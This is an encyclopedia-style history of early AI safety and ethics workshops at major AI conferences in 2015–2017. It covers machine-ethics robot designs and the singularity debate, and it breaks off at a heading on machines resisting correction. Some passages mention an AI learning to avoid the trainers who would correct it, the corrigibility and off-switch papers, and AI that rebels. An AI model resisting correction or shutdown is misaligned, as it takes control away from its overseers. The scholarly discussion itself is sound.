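# Early AI safety workshops and sessions at mainstream AI conferences, 2015–2017

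## AI conferences and AI safety before 2015

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Until about 2014, most warnings about very capable AI came from outside the field, and AI research conferences included little work on the subject. Between 2015 and 2017, four of the main conferences, AAAI, IJCAI, ICML and NIPS, added AI safety to their programs, first through workshops and symposia and later through refereed papers. Questions about the fairness, reliability and social effects of systems already in use entered the programs during the same years.

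Judging the significance of that entry requires knowing how the conferences work, because a workshop talk and a paper in the proceedings are very different achievements.

### The four conferences

Two of the four conferences cover AI as a whole. One is the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The conference is also called AAAI. The other is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which has met since 1969, every two years until 2015 and annually from 2016. The remaining two, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (abbreviated NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS since), focus on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data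 instead of following rules written by a programmer.

In most sciences, researchers present work in progress at conferences and are judged by the journal articles that follow. Computer scientists largely reversed this. The Computing Research Association (CRA), a North American body, explained why in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo to the people who decide on promotions. According to the memo, a conference paper took about seven months to reach print, against one to two years for a journal article, and received four or five evaluations rather than two or three. This argument applied mainly to experimental work, and theorists continued to revise their conference papers for journals. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, a restatement of CRA's advice, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) still named rigorously reviewed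 conferences as the field's primary venue, on a par with journals or preferred to them.

Citation counts support the preference for conferences only in the case of elite ones. Vrettas and Sanderson, in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, analyzed more than 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers. They found that a small number of elite conferences had the highest average citation rate of any kind of publication, but conferences overall did no better than journals. They also summarize an earlier comparison by Freyne and colleagues, covering AI, machine learning and two neighboring fields, in which the best journals did better than every conference in the sample. The standing of conferences therefore rests partly on custom, but the custom had consequences because CRA's advice concerned the evidence universities use to hire and promote.

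### Kinds of conference session

The *main track* consists of the conference's own refereed papers. Authors submit complete papers, a program committee of researchers reviews them, and the accepted ones appear in the proceedings. For AAAI-15, held in January 2015, 974 committee members and 89 senior members chose 539 of 1,991 papers, or about 27% (Morris, Koenig and colleagues, 2015, *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*).

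Some papers in a volume of proceedings bypassed that selection process. AAAI-15 also had a track for senior researchers, who could offer either a survey of a body of work or a "Blue Sky" talk, which presented a vision intended to start new research. Other senior researchers reviewed the 30 submissions and accepted 20, and the accompanying papers appeared in the same proceedings. Counting safety papers at a conference therefore requires checking which track each one came from.

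A *workshop* is a meeting of a day or half a day attached to a conference. The conference chooses which workshops to host, and each workshop's organizers choose its papers. IJCAI's (2015) selection criteria for its 2016 workshops included the topic's interest to the expected audience, the balance of topics across all workshops, and the organizers' experience. It wanted two to four organizers, not all from the same institution. NIPS (2015) described its workshops as an informal forum and encouraged controversial issues and open problems. It gave preference to proposals that left plenty of time for discussion and brought in outsiders as well as NIPS regulars. A subject with few results and many disputes could meet these criteria long before it could fill a session of the main track.

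AAAI printed the papers from each of its 2016 workshops as technical reports (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016, *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*). IJCAI asked its workshop organizers only for a set of workshop notes, and was still considering whether to print reports of the workshops in an archival publication. Audiences could also be small, with 25 to 65 people at each 2016 AAAI workshop, according to the abstract of the AAAI report.

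In 2015 NIPS added the *symposium* as an experimental format. The call for proposals allowed up to three parallel symposia, running from 3 p.m. to 9 p.m., each on a broad theme of wider interest than a workshop's (NIPS, 2015). It recommended a program of invited speakers, and the conference's general chairs had to approve any change to the program after acceptance. NIPS (2015) announced three symposia and thirty-eight workshops. In 2016 the conference offered symposium rooms for up to 1,300 people, and one for 4,500, while most workshop rooms held up to 300 (NIPS, 2016). A symposium thus gave a subject a large audience and some endorsement from the conference, but it did not put technical results through peer review.

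AAAI holds its Spring and Fall Symposia apart from the main conference. Each lasts two and a half days and is meant for about 40 participants. AAAI intended them for speculative work and for communities still forming, and it turned away topics that already had a yearly conference or workshop (AAAI, 2016).

Organizers choose speakers for *panels* and *invited talks* based on their standing or views, without refereeing a paper beforehand. A talk to the whole conference is an honor for the speaker and can reach more people than any single paper, but it need not contain a new result.

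### Some technical terms

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a delivery robot. It need not be conscious. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Given a state *s* (a description of the situation), the policy π either picks an action *a* or assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each possible action.

A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. The designer of a delivery robot might give it +10 for each parcel that arrives and −1 for each minute that passes. In *reinforcement learning* the agent improves its policy by trial and error so as to raise the total it can expect over time,

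E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot in the example has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, since neither term mentions vases. Much of the work on long-term safety begins from gaps of this sort between the reward function and what the designer wanted.

A *utility function* U assigns a number to a whole outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. An expected-utility maximizer chooses the action with the largest value of

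Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*),

the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of each outcome's probability given the action multiplied by its utility. The discounted total of rewards is one possible utility function over a whole history of events, and for that reason authors sometimes move between the two terms without comment.

Machine learning researchers divide their examples into *training data*, from which the system learns, and *test data*, which they hold back to measure how well it does on cases it has not seen. A good test score predicts good performance in use only if the real-world cases resemble the test cases.

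### Near-term and long-term safety

*Near-term safety* concerns failures and harms of systems that are in use or close to it, such as a medical program that gives bad advice about an unusual patient or a lending program that treats one group of applicants worse than another. *Long-term safety* is research on how to keep AI systems that are much more capable than those of the time under human control and in line with human aims. The terms distinguish kinds of system rather than degrees of harm, since a near-term failure can kill people.

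Long-term safety research overlaps with other AI research. A method that explains how a program reached its decision, or checks in advance how the program will behave, may be useful to both. This overlap let people with quite different worries share a workshop, but it also makes it hard to say afterwards which papers count as long-term safety.

### Machine ethics, 2005

AAAI held a symposium on the ethics of AI, *Machine Ethics*, near Washington on November 4–6, 2005, a decade before the workshops of 2015. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen cochaired it, and it was one of eight symposia in that year's Fall Symposium Series. In a later book, also titled *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson define the field as the attempt to give a machine ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas it may meet, so that it behaves responsibly through its own decisions.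 They distinguish this from the ordinary ethics of technology, which addresses the people who use machines.

The technical report contains nineteen papers and a preface (AAAI, 2005). Some authors started from a moral theory and asked how to program it. One paper is about a mobile robot that follows utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, and another is about controlling robots with deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission. Other authors doubted the project or discussed the legal status of machines.

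The 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics gave little space to highly capable AI, at least according to Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin. The organizers had rejected his paper on the ethics and politics of super-intelligent machines, though they offered him a poster and a short abstract. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* he blamed poor reviewing and also made a technical complaint. He wrote that all but one of the papers on implementation expressed ethics in logic, whereas an intelligent machine learns from rewards, and its learned model of the world could override logical rules. He therefore argued that ethics had to be built into the rewards. His count may be slightly off, since the symposium report also includes a paper on what statistics could do for ethics, and his account leaves out the reviewers' side. But later research on value alignment,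 the attempt to make a system's objective match what people want, focused roughly where he wanted, on the objective from which the machine learns.

### The AAAI presidential panel, 2008–2009

Three years later Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its twenty-five members were established AI researchers, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They conferred by email and telephone for several months before meeting at Asilomar, California, on February 21–22, 2009. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists nineteen of them as attending. The choice of Asilomar recalled the 1975 meeting there at which molecular biologists considered the risks of recombinant DNA.

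According to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), one group studied near-term concerns, another the more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third the legal and ethical questions. The main record of their conclusions is an interim report by the two chairs, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). The panel's members doubted that there would be a large-scale loss of control or an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The long-term group proposed outreach to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to turn attention back to shorter-term challenges.

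Yet the same group saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could assess its likelihood. The near-term group recommended work on privacy, on programs that explain their reasoning, on smooth handovers between automated and human control, and on defenses against malicious software that learns. The third group discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen damage, and what it means for a machine to display feelings it does not have. Several of these topics returned under new names in the workshops of 2015–2017.

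Horvitz and Selman presented the findings at IJCAI in July 2009, where they and six panelists had one hour, according to the program in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The session had no call for papers and did not lead to a series of meetings. In 2014 Horvitz traced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project to examine AI's effects on society, back to the panel. Selman says the start was slow because nobody on the panel felt much urgency. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, he recalled that the warnings of risk had come from outside AI and had struck the members as too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. He cites no survey, but his impression carries some weight because he had cochaired the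 skeptical panel.

### The IJCAI panel of 2013

In August 2013, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, chaired a panel at IJCAI in Beijing called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" The fullest account is *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013), a blog post that one of the speakers, Joanna Bryson, wrote from memory the same month. Bryson, then at the University of Bath, had been writing on the ethics of AI and robots since 1996. The other speakers were Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI; Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center for research on large-scale risks; and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. Each speaker had at most ten minutes, which left about half of the 90-minute session for discussion.

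The speakers argued over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. Bryson granted that people predict catastrophe far more often than it happens, but pointed out that whole cultures and peoples have been wiped out. One of the optimists replied that this had only ever happened to some group, never to everyone, and she answered that groups are getting bigger. An audience member asked what the speakers recommended. As Bryson remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to organize themselves as scientists working on biological weapons had done, and to do better than the physicists. Bryson proposed that an AI system that presents itself as a person should be designed so that it neither suffers from being subordinate nor wants to be in charge. Thrun was extremely optimistic. Bryson would have called the subject AI ethics, but Russell resisted that name.

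The panel was on a Friday afternoon with no contributed talks after it, and the speakers wondered whether anyone would come. The hall was full, fuller than for many of the plenary sessions. Bryson concluded that the attendees, mostly engineers, cared about the topic, though curiosity could equally explain the turnout. The turnout suggested that a session on long-term AI could draw a crowd at a mainstream conference, but the panel produced no papers by which to judge anything more.

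### Events from 2014 to 2018

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of machines more intelligent than people. In January 2015, a few weeks before AAAI-15 opened in Austin, AI researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of the field. The table lists the main events that took place at the four conferences or grew out of them.

| Date | Event | Venue | Type of session and organizers |
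|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), first of a series | NIPS, Montréal | Workshop |
| January 2015 | Artificial Intelligence and Ethics | AAAI-15, Austin | Workshop |
| December 10, 2015 | Algorithms Among Us: the Societal Impacts of Machine Learning | NIPS, Montréal | Symposium |
| February 2016 | AI, Ethics, and Society | AAAI-16, Phoenix | Workshop; Toby Walsh (chair), Richard Mallah (afternoon program) |
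| June 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML, New York | Workshop |
| June 2016 | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning | ICML, New York | Workshop |
| July 2016 | Ethics for Artificial Intelligence | IJCAI-16, New York | Workshop |
| December 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | NIPS, Barcelona | Workshop |
| December 2016 | Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems | NIPS, Barcelona | Workshop |
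| February 2017 | AI, Ethics, and Society | AAAI-17, San Francisco | Workshop |
| August 2017 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML, Sydney | Workshop |
| August 2017 | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning | ICML, Sydney | Workshop |
| December 7, 2017 | Interpretable Machine Learning | NIPS, Long Beach | Symposium |
| February 2018 | AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), first meeting | New Orleans | Conference with its own proceedings; AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) |
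| February 2018 | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*), first meeting | New York | Conference with its own proceedings |

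## The AI ethics workshops at AAAI and IJCAI, 2015–2017

AAAI hosted a one-day workshop on AI and ethics at each of its conferences from 2015 to 2017, and IJCAI hosted one in 2016. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, edited the papers of the first AAAI workshop and chaired the other two. Much of the debate was about how to build ethics into a machine and whether machine intelligence might suddenly far surpass human intelligence.

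### Austin, January 2015

The first workshop, Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, took place on January 25, 2015. Walsh (2015) collected the papers in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop*, and AAAI's contents page, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, lists fourteen. Judging by their titles, about five concern long-term safety, including "Corrigibility", on systems that cooperate with correction, and a paper on agents whose source of reward becomes corrupted. The rest include papers on robots in ethical conflicts, machines that keep secrets, the future of work, and science fiction as a way to teach AI ethics. The workshop covered both machine ethics and long-term safety, unlike the 2005 symposium that rejected Hibbard's paper.

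Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at Liverpool, presented one of the papers and described the day in a University of Liverpool blog post, *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015). She wrote that nearly all the talks on ethical dilemmas used the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A train is about to kill five people tied to the track, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. The speakers added a computer to the story. One question was whether a computer that only advises the person at the lever may claim that the side track is empty, or tell the person that pulling the lever would make them a hero. Another paper was about what makes people trust a computer so much that they stop using their own judgment.

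The participants also discussed the economic effects of AI, Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on autonomous weapons, and how to teach ethics to computer science students.

### Two designs for an ethical machine

Dennis's own paper was about a robot whose ethics sits in a separate component. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, call the component a consequence engine. It comes between the list of actions open to the robot and the routine that picks one of them, and it works as follows:

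1. The engine simulates each available action and notes what would happen to the humans and to the robot.
2. It gives each outcome a severity score, for example 0 if the actor is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. It keeps only the actions with the lowest total for humans, and from those it keeps the ones with the lowest total for the robot.
3. The robot's ordinary routine then chooses from what is left, taking the action that brings it closest to its goal.

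In the test case, a person is walking toward a hole. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but here keeping clear would let the person fall in (10), while getting in the way would cause a collision (4). The engine therefore rules out every action that keeps the robot clear of the person, and the robot deliberately collides with them. Because humans come first in the order, no benefit to the robot can outweigh a worse outcome for a human.

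Winfield and two coauthors had already tried the idea on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, with other e-pucks playing the humans. When one "human" was in danger, the robot saved it every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Such trials give a success rate but cannot cover every situation the robot might meet. Dennis and Fisher brought in *model checking*, in which one program works through every possible run of another and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them. To keep the number of situations finite, the team reduced the world to a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole.

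The model checker proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. It did prove the narrower claim that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the robot never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. A second tool, which calculated probabilities, found that the first human never fell and the second fell about 72% of the time.

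The team then checked the engine on its own, with four abstract actions and all 65,536 possible combinations of predicted outcomes. The engine selected an action that it predicted would drop a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. This proof is a strong result about how the engine chooses, but it doesn't cover whether the predictions are right, so a robot with a poor simulator could satisfy it and still let people fall.

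Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who had helped to run the 2005 symposium, brought a different design to Austin, in which the robot uses an ethical principle to make all its decisions. Their paper *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* argues that explicit principles should guide such machines and should come from a consensus of ethicists. The ethicists judge a set of cases, and from their judgments a program learns a principle for deciding which of any two actions is preferable. The robot uses the principle to rank its possible actions and performs the highest-ranked one. Their poster about one of their robots, *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, lists the duties that the principle weighs. These include honoring commitments and maximizing readiness as well as minimizing harm and respecting autonomy, so the robot has no separate routine for its practical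 goals.

The Andersons' test is an "ethical Turing test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its answers pass for a person's. It compares the machine's choices with those of a board of ethicists, whose explanations then help refine the principle.

One of the Andersons' own cases shows how the designs differ. A patient at home refuses to take a medicine, and the robot must decide whether to tell a health professional, against the patient's wishes, or say nothing.

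A programmer has to set the consequence engine's scores in advance. If a missed dose scores 10 and a breach of privacy scores 4, the robot will always tell the professional, even when the medicine is a vitamin pill. If the programmer lowers the missed dose to 2, the robot will also keep quiet about a heart drug. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that in their language an outcome is equally bad in all circumstances, and they give the conflict between privacy and reporting in the home as a case where this is too simple. The programmer could split "missed dose" into a harmless kind and a dangerous kind, but that would amount to settling the dilemma by hand before the robot is switched on.

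In the Andersons' design, the ethicists might rule that the robot should respect a patient's refusal of a vitamin but report a refusal of a heart drug. If the program grades harm and autonomy by degree, it can learn roughly how much harm justifies overriding the patient, and apply that to a painkiller that no ethicist has considered. This gives a weaker guarantee than a model checker, which covers every case, because the program is compared with ethicists on only a sample.

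The method also requires the ethicists to agree. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) thought this likely in many areas, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Others were less sure. Hokkaido University's *Morality here and there* (2015), a note by an attendee who met the Andersons in Austin, mentions possible plans to test moral algorithms on people from different cultures. In an abstract for the 2016 IJCAI workshop, Nicholaos Jones noted that experts often disagree about which norm takes priority, and proposed a statistic for how well a robot's judgments agree with those of a divided panel.

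In the discussion after Dennis's talk, as she recalled on the University of Liverpool blog, people questioned whether ethics could remain a separate layer on top of the robot's other decisions once situations became more complex. Many of those present preferred a single utility function that combines ethical and practical considerations in one number.

Her paper contains an example of what they feared, although it does not present it that way. On the grid, the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. The robot could not yet tell that anyone was in danger, so the engine did not rule out that move. But from the corner, the hole lay between the robot and the second human, so the goal-seeking routine had put the robot where the ethical layer could not rescue anyone. Part of the fault lies with the engine, which simulates only one action ahead, and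 a single utility function with the same limit could make the same mistake. Looking further ahead would help both designs, but the separate layer would then have to judge whole plans and would lose much of its simplicity.

The two designs were also more similar than the debate suggests. Winfield's original e-pucks used a single weighted score that combined closeness to the goal with danger to the robot and the humans, and with suitable weights such a score gives the same ranking as the layer. The argument for a separate layer is that people can inspect it and prove things about it. Dennis found that her audience liked this part of the argument, that a machine should be *known* to behave ethically. A system with a single learned utility function might also learn to avoid the trainers who would correct it, which was the concern of the corrigibility paper.

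That June, Anderson and Anderson published an article in the journal *Industrial Robot* with nearly the same title as their workshop paper. Their 2018 paper with Berenz, in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, describes their design operating in a simulated and a real eldercare robot. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses both designs among the proposals for ethical machines that include a formal evaluation.

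### Phoenix, February 2016

The second workshop, AI, Ethics, and Society, met on February 13, 2016. The call for papers was blunter than most at an AI conference. *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), from the Future of Life Institute, includes AI as a threat to humanity or its savior among the topics. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from new technology.

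The morning had seven talks and six posters. Benjamin Kuipers spoke on human-like morality for robots and Joanna Bryson on the design of ethical systems. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions. Miles Brundage talked about modeling progress in AI, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville classified the ways an AI could become dangerous. Jessica Taylor presented quantilizers, a design for limited optimization. One poster formalized the goals that very different agents might share, and two others addressed learning human values, one of them through stories. AAAI's list of published papers, *AI, Ethics, and Society*, includes eleven of the thirteen contributions. The two missing are Bryson's talk and Walsh's, which was the most disputed of the day.

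In the afternoon, about a dozen researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute gave short talks. Most of the talks were about future systems, but two dealt with weaknesses in image recognition that already mattered. Conn (2016) reports in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, written for the institute, that Fuxin Li explained how changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a program misidentify it. Benjamin Rubinstein showed how small changes to an image of one face can lead a system to mistake it for someone else's.

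Records differ on who sat on the closing panel. The institute's schedule and the report in *AI Magazine* by Albrecht and colleagues both list Stuart Russell, Vincent Conitzer, David Parkes, Percy Liang, Stefano Ermon and Rubinstein. Conn also lists Conitzer, Ermon and Rubinstein, but with Francesca Rossi, Nate Soares, Yampolskiy and Tom Dietterich. Her version is probably right, because a captioned photograph supports it, and the magazine lists the names in exactly the same order as the schedule, which was marked tentative and appeared almost three weeks before the event. On Conn's account, Dietterich, then president of AAAI, spent an hour publicly debating the next steps for safety research.

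The panelists worried about designers who use AI unethically and hackers who misuse a good system. One suggestion was an AI that helps voters find the candidate who would best serve their needs, and the reply was that its makers could secretly build it to favor someone. Judy Goldsmith asked from the audience whether an AI should be able to feel pain, which led to a long discussion of whether anyone could or should create a being that suffers.

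### Walsh's argument against a singularity

Walsh's talk was called "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen". The written version, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), defines the singularity as the point at which a machine is intelligent enough to redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. Walsh expected machines to surpass people in 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that their intelligence would grow in this runaway way. He noted at the outset that whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but he assumed for the sake of argument that a reasonable scale exists.

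His six arguments each attack a premise on which a runaway might rest:

1. *Faster thinking brings greater intelligence.* A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a faster chip may not be able to shorten.
2. *Human-level intelligence is a tipping point.* Human intelligence is one part of a range that runs from the cockroach through the mouse, and nothing suggests that the threshold lies exactly there. Some people answer that only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes the conclusion, because nobody knows whether we are clever enough to design a machine that could start the process.
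3. *A machine that is good at tasks will be good at improving itself.* Deep learning had made programs much better at recognizing speech, but recognizing speech had not made deep learning any better. People had done that, with effort. People, for that matter, find it far easier to get better at a task than to get better at learning. In Phoenix, Walsh remarked that a new language is as hard to learn as it ever was.
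4. *Each generation improves by about the same proportion.* Most AI systems have shown large early gains followed by small ones. The problems may also get harder as a science advances, which Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake".
5. *No limit stands in the way.* Physics limits any machine, and complex systems have limits of their own, such as the number of stable relationships a primate can keep up. The ceiling on intelligence may be far above us or not far at all.
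6. *Enough intelligence will solve the problems that remain.* The work needed for some problems grows faster than exponentially with their size, and others are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every instance. Faster growth in computing power does not change that.

These premises are not equally important. If the first is false, a machine might still run away by finding better algorithms. The third and fourth concern how a runaway would happen, and Walsh counted the third among the strongest arguments.

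The fourth can be put in numbers. Let a machine start with intelligence 1, let its first redesign add 1/2, and let every later redesign add half as much as the one before. After *n* redesigns it has reached

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ,

which is about 1.999 after ten redesigns and stays below 2 forever. The machine never stops improving and never doubles its intelligence.

Conn reports that audience members disagreed aloud during and after the talk, offering various arguments for why an explosion could be likely. Yampolskiy, who had spoken in the same session, published the most detailed reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He addresses Walsh's arguments in order and thanks Walsh for encouraging the work. He had drawn up a very similar list a year before Walsh, though he leaned more toward the view that a singularity will happen.

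On diminishing returns he pointed to another series,

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

in which the gains also shrink but the total eventually passes any number one cares to name. So shrinking gains do not imply a ceiling. This is correct, but it does less damage to Walsh than it seems to. The series passes 2 at the fourth term and needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, which is about as far from an explosion as unlimited growth can get, unless the generations also follow one another faster and faster. Yampolskiy's other point is better. A machine that is improving may also get better at finding improvements, and then the gains need not shrink at all. Neither paper offers evidence about which pattern a real self-improving system would follow.

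He also argued that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, though he admitted that this was speculation and thought Walsh's claim was too. He replied that limits on intelligence may be so far off that growth would still look like an explosion to us, and that a machine need not solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent. On the third premise, he said that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, but he called Walsh's point probably the strongest of the objections because nobody knows whether the improvements are there to find. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds Bostrom's argument that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, and Kaj Sotala's argument that better mental representations could improve the quality of its thinking as well as the speed.

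A bounded gain can also be very large. The total in Walsh's example approaches 2 because the first redesign adds 1/2 and each later gain is half the one before. If the first redesign added 10 and later gains still halved, the total would approach 21. Even a doubling might put a machine that starts at the human level beyond human control, though it is unclear what "twice as intelligent" would mean. Machines could therefore become unmanageable without exponential growth. Walsh expected superhuman machines anyway and did not present his argument as a reason to think they would stay manageable.

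Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, got a laugh by pointing out that Walsh was saying a singularity might not happen and the audience was saying it might, and that these views are consistent. He added that as long as nobody is sure, it is wise to do research and plan ahead. His conclusion also assumes that the chance is more than negligible and that research done now could help, and nobody in Conn's account challenged either assumption. Walsh wanted planning too, though mainly for other problems. He had been a main author of an open letter on autonomous weapons, and he ended his talk with weapons and job losses.

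### IJCAI in Buenos Aires and New York

IJCAI was slower to take up the subject. IJCAI (2015) lists no workshops on ethics or safety for its July 2015 conference in Buenos Aires. The subject came up in events for a general audience. In a series of non-technical talks, Russell gave "Killer robots, the end of humanity, and all that", about the campaign against autonomous weapons and the fear of an existential threat, and Barbara Grosz introduced the One Hundred Year Study. A panel called "Who speaks for AI?", with Grosz, Russell, Rossi, Maria Gini and Manuela Veloso, discussed the field's lack of an authoritative voice. IJCAI's *Who speaks for AI?* (2015), which describes the panel, complains of ill-informed speculation and asks what part researchers should play in informing the public, for instance about existential risks, a role that did not require them to do research on those risks.

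Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired both the panel and the conference, helped organize a workshop a year later. Ethics for Artificial Intelligence met in New York on July 9, 2016, just before IJCAI-16. His fellow organizers were Peter Millican and Paula Boddington, also of Oxford, and Christopher Megone of Leeds. According to the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), much of the debate about the dangers of AI had taken place in a "scientific vacuum", without the experience of people who work in the field. The ten-member program committee included Russell, Rossi, Bryson, Conitzer, Michael Fisher from the team behind the verified layer, and Bart Selman, who had cochaired AAAI's skeptical panel of 2008–2009. The Future of Life Institute funded bursaries.

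The University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York* (2016) summarizes the talks, most of which were allotted about 40 minutes. The morning was largely about systems that already existed or soon would. Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Bryson reported early findings that people form a more accurate picture of a robot if it shows how it selects its actions. Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan used automated traders as a test case for regulating autonomous agents in general. Ugo Pagallo, drawing on Japanese thinking, recommended special zones with lighter regulation, where lawmakers could learn what rules robots need. Rossi observed that preferences and ethical theories both rank actions, and asked whether existing methods for modeling preferences could therefore model ethics.

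The afternoon talks were about long-term AI, and the speakers disagreed about what the problem was. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued that it was partly one of language, because the word "autonomy" leads people to credit machines with something like human autonomy. They also argued that public fear of uncontrollable AI draws attention away from the people who design and deploy each system, and may impede research. Walsh repeated his case against the singularity. Soares followed with "The Value Learning Problem", on systems that learn what to value from data. Federico Pistono and Yampolskiy considered how someone might build a harmful AI on purpose.

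The last speaker, Wolfhart Totschnig, argued that trying to control a superintelligence rests on doubtful assumptions about intelligent agents and might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. He thought a superintelligence would pose a political problem, namely how agents that can hurt each other can live together peacefully. This was a more basic challenge to long-term safety research than Walsh's, which did not dispute the need for control. However, Totschnig's argument assumes that people would still be able to hurt a superintelligence.

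Whether IJCAI-17, in Melbourne, continued with a comparable workshop remains to be established.

### San Francisco, February 2017

The third AAAI workshop met on February 4, 2017. Walsh chaired an organizing committee that also included Boddington, Brundage, Bryson, Goldsmith and Kuipers, all of whom had taken part in at least one of the two meetings in 2016. The list of topics in UNSW's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017) no longer includes AI as a threat or savior. It instead includes two topics that are easier to address in a technical paper, "value alignment in autonomous systems" and the measurement of progress in AI.

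The program had ten contributed talks and one invited talk, by Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, on AI for social good. Several talks covered machine ethics. The Andersons returned with Vincent Berenz to present a working version of their design, Rossi and two coauthors discussed compact models of ethical theories, and Conitzer and colleagues discussed frameworks for moral decisions. Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell contributed a talk on the off switch. Other speakers discussed the case against AI itself, AI systems that rebel, and standards for managing risk.

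The day closed with a panel called "Value Alignment: what and how?", with Conitzer, Russell, Matthias Scheutz and Walsh. Scheutz had just given a talk with Thomas Arnold and Daniel Kasenberg on whether value alignment was enough to keep systems accountable. Researchers continued to discuss the long-term question despite the new vocabulary. When AIES first met a year later, the opening panel in the AIES (2018) program was about the consequences of superhuman intelligence.

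## Shutdown and correction: from a 2015 workshop paper to refereed proceedings

One of the long-term safety papers at the 2015 workshop in Austin was about machines that their makers want to correct or switch off. Papers on two other forms of this problem appeared in refereed proceedings over the next two years.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its name. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of very capable AI. The fourth author, Stuart Armstrong, was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's October 2014 announcement, *New paper*, presented corrigibility as a new problem area in "Friendly AI research", MIRI's term for work on AI with benign goals.

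### Why a machine might resist correction

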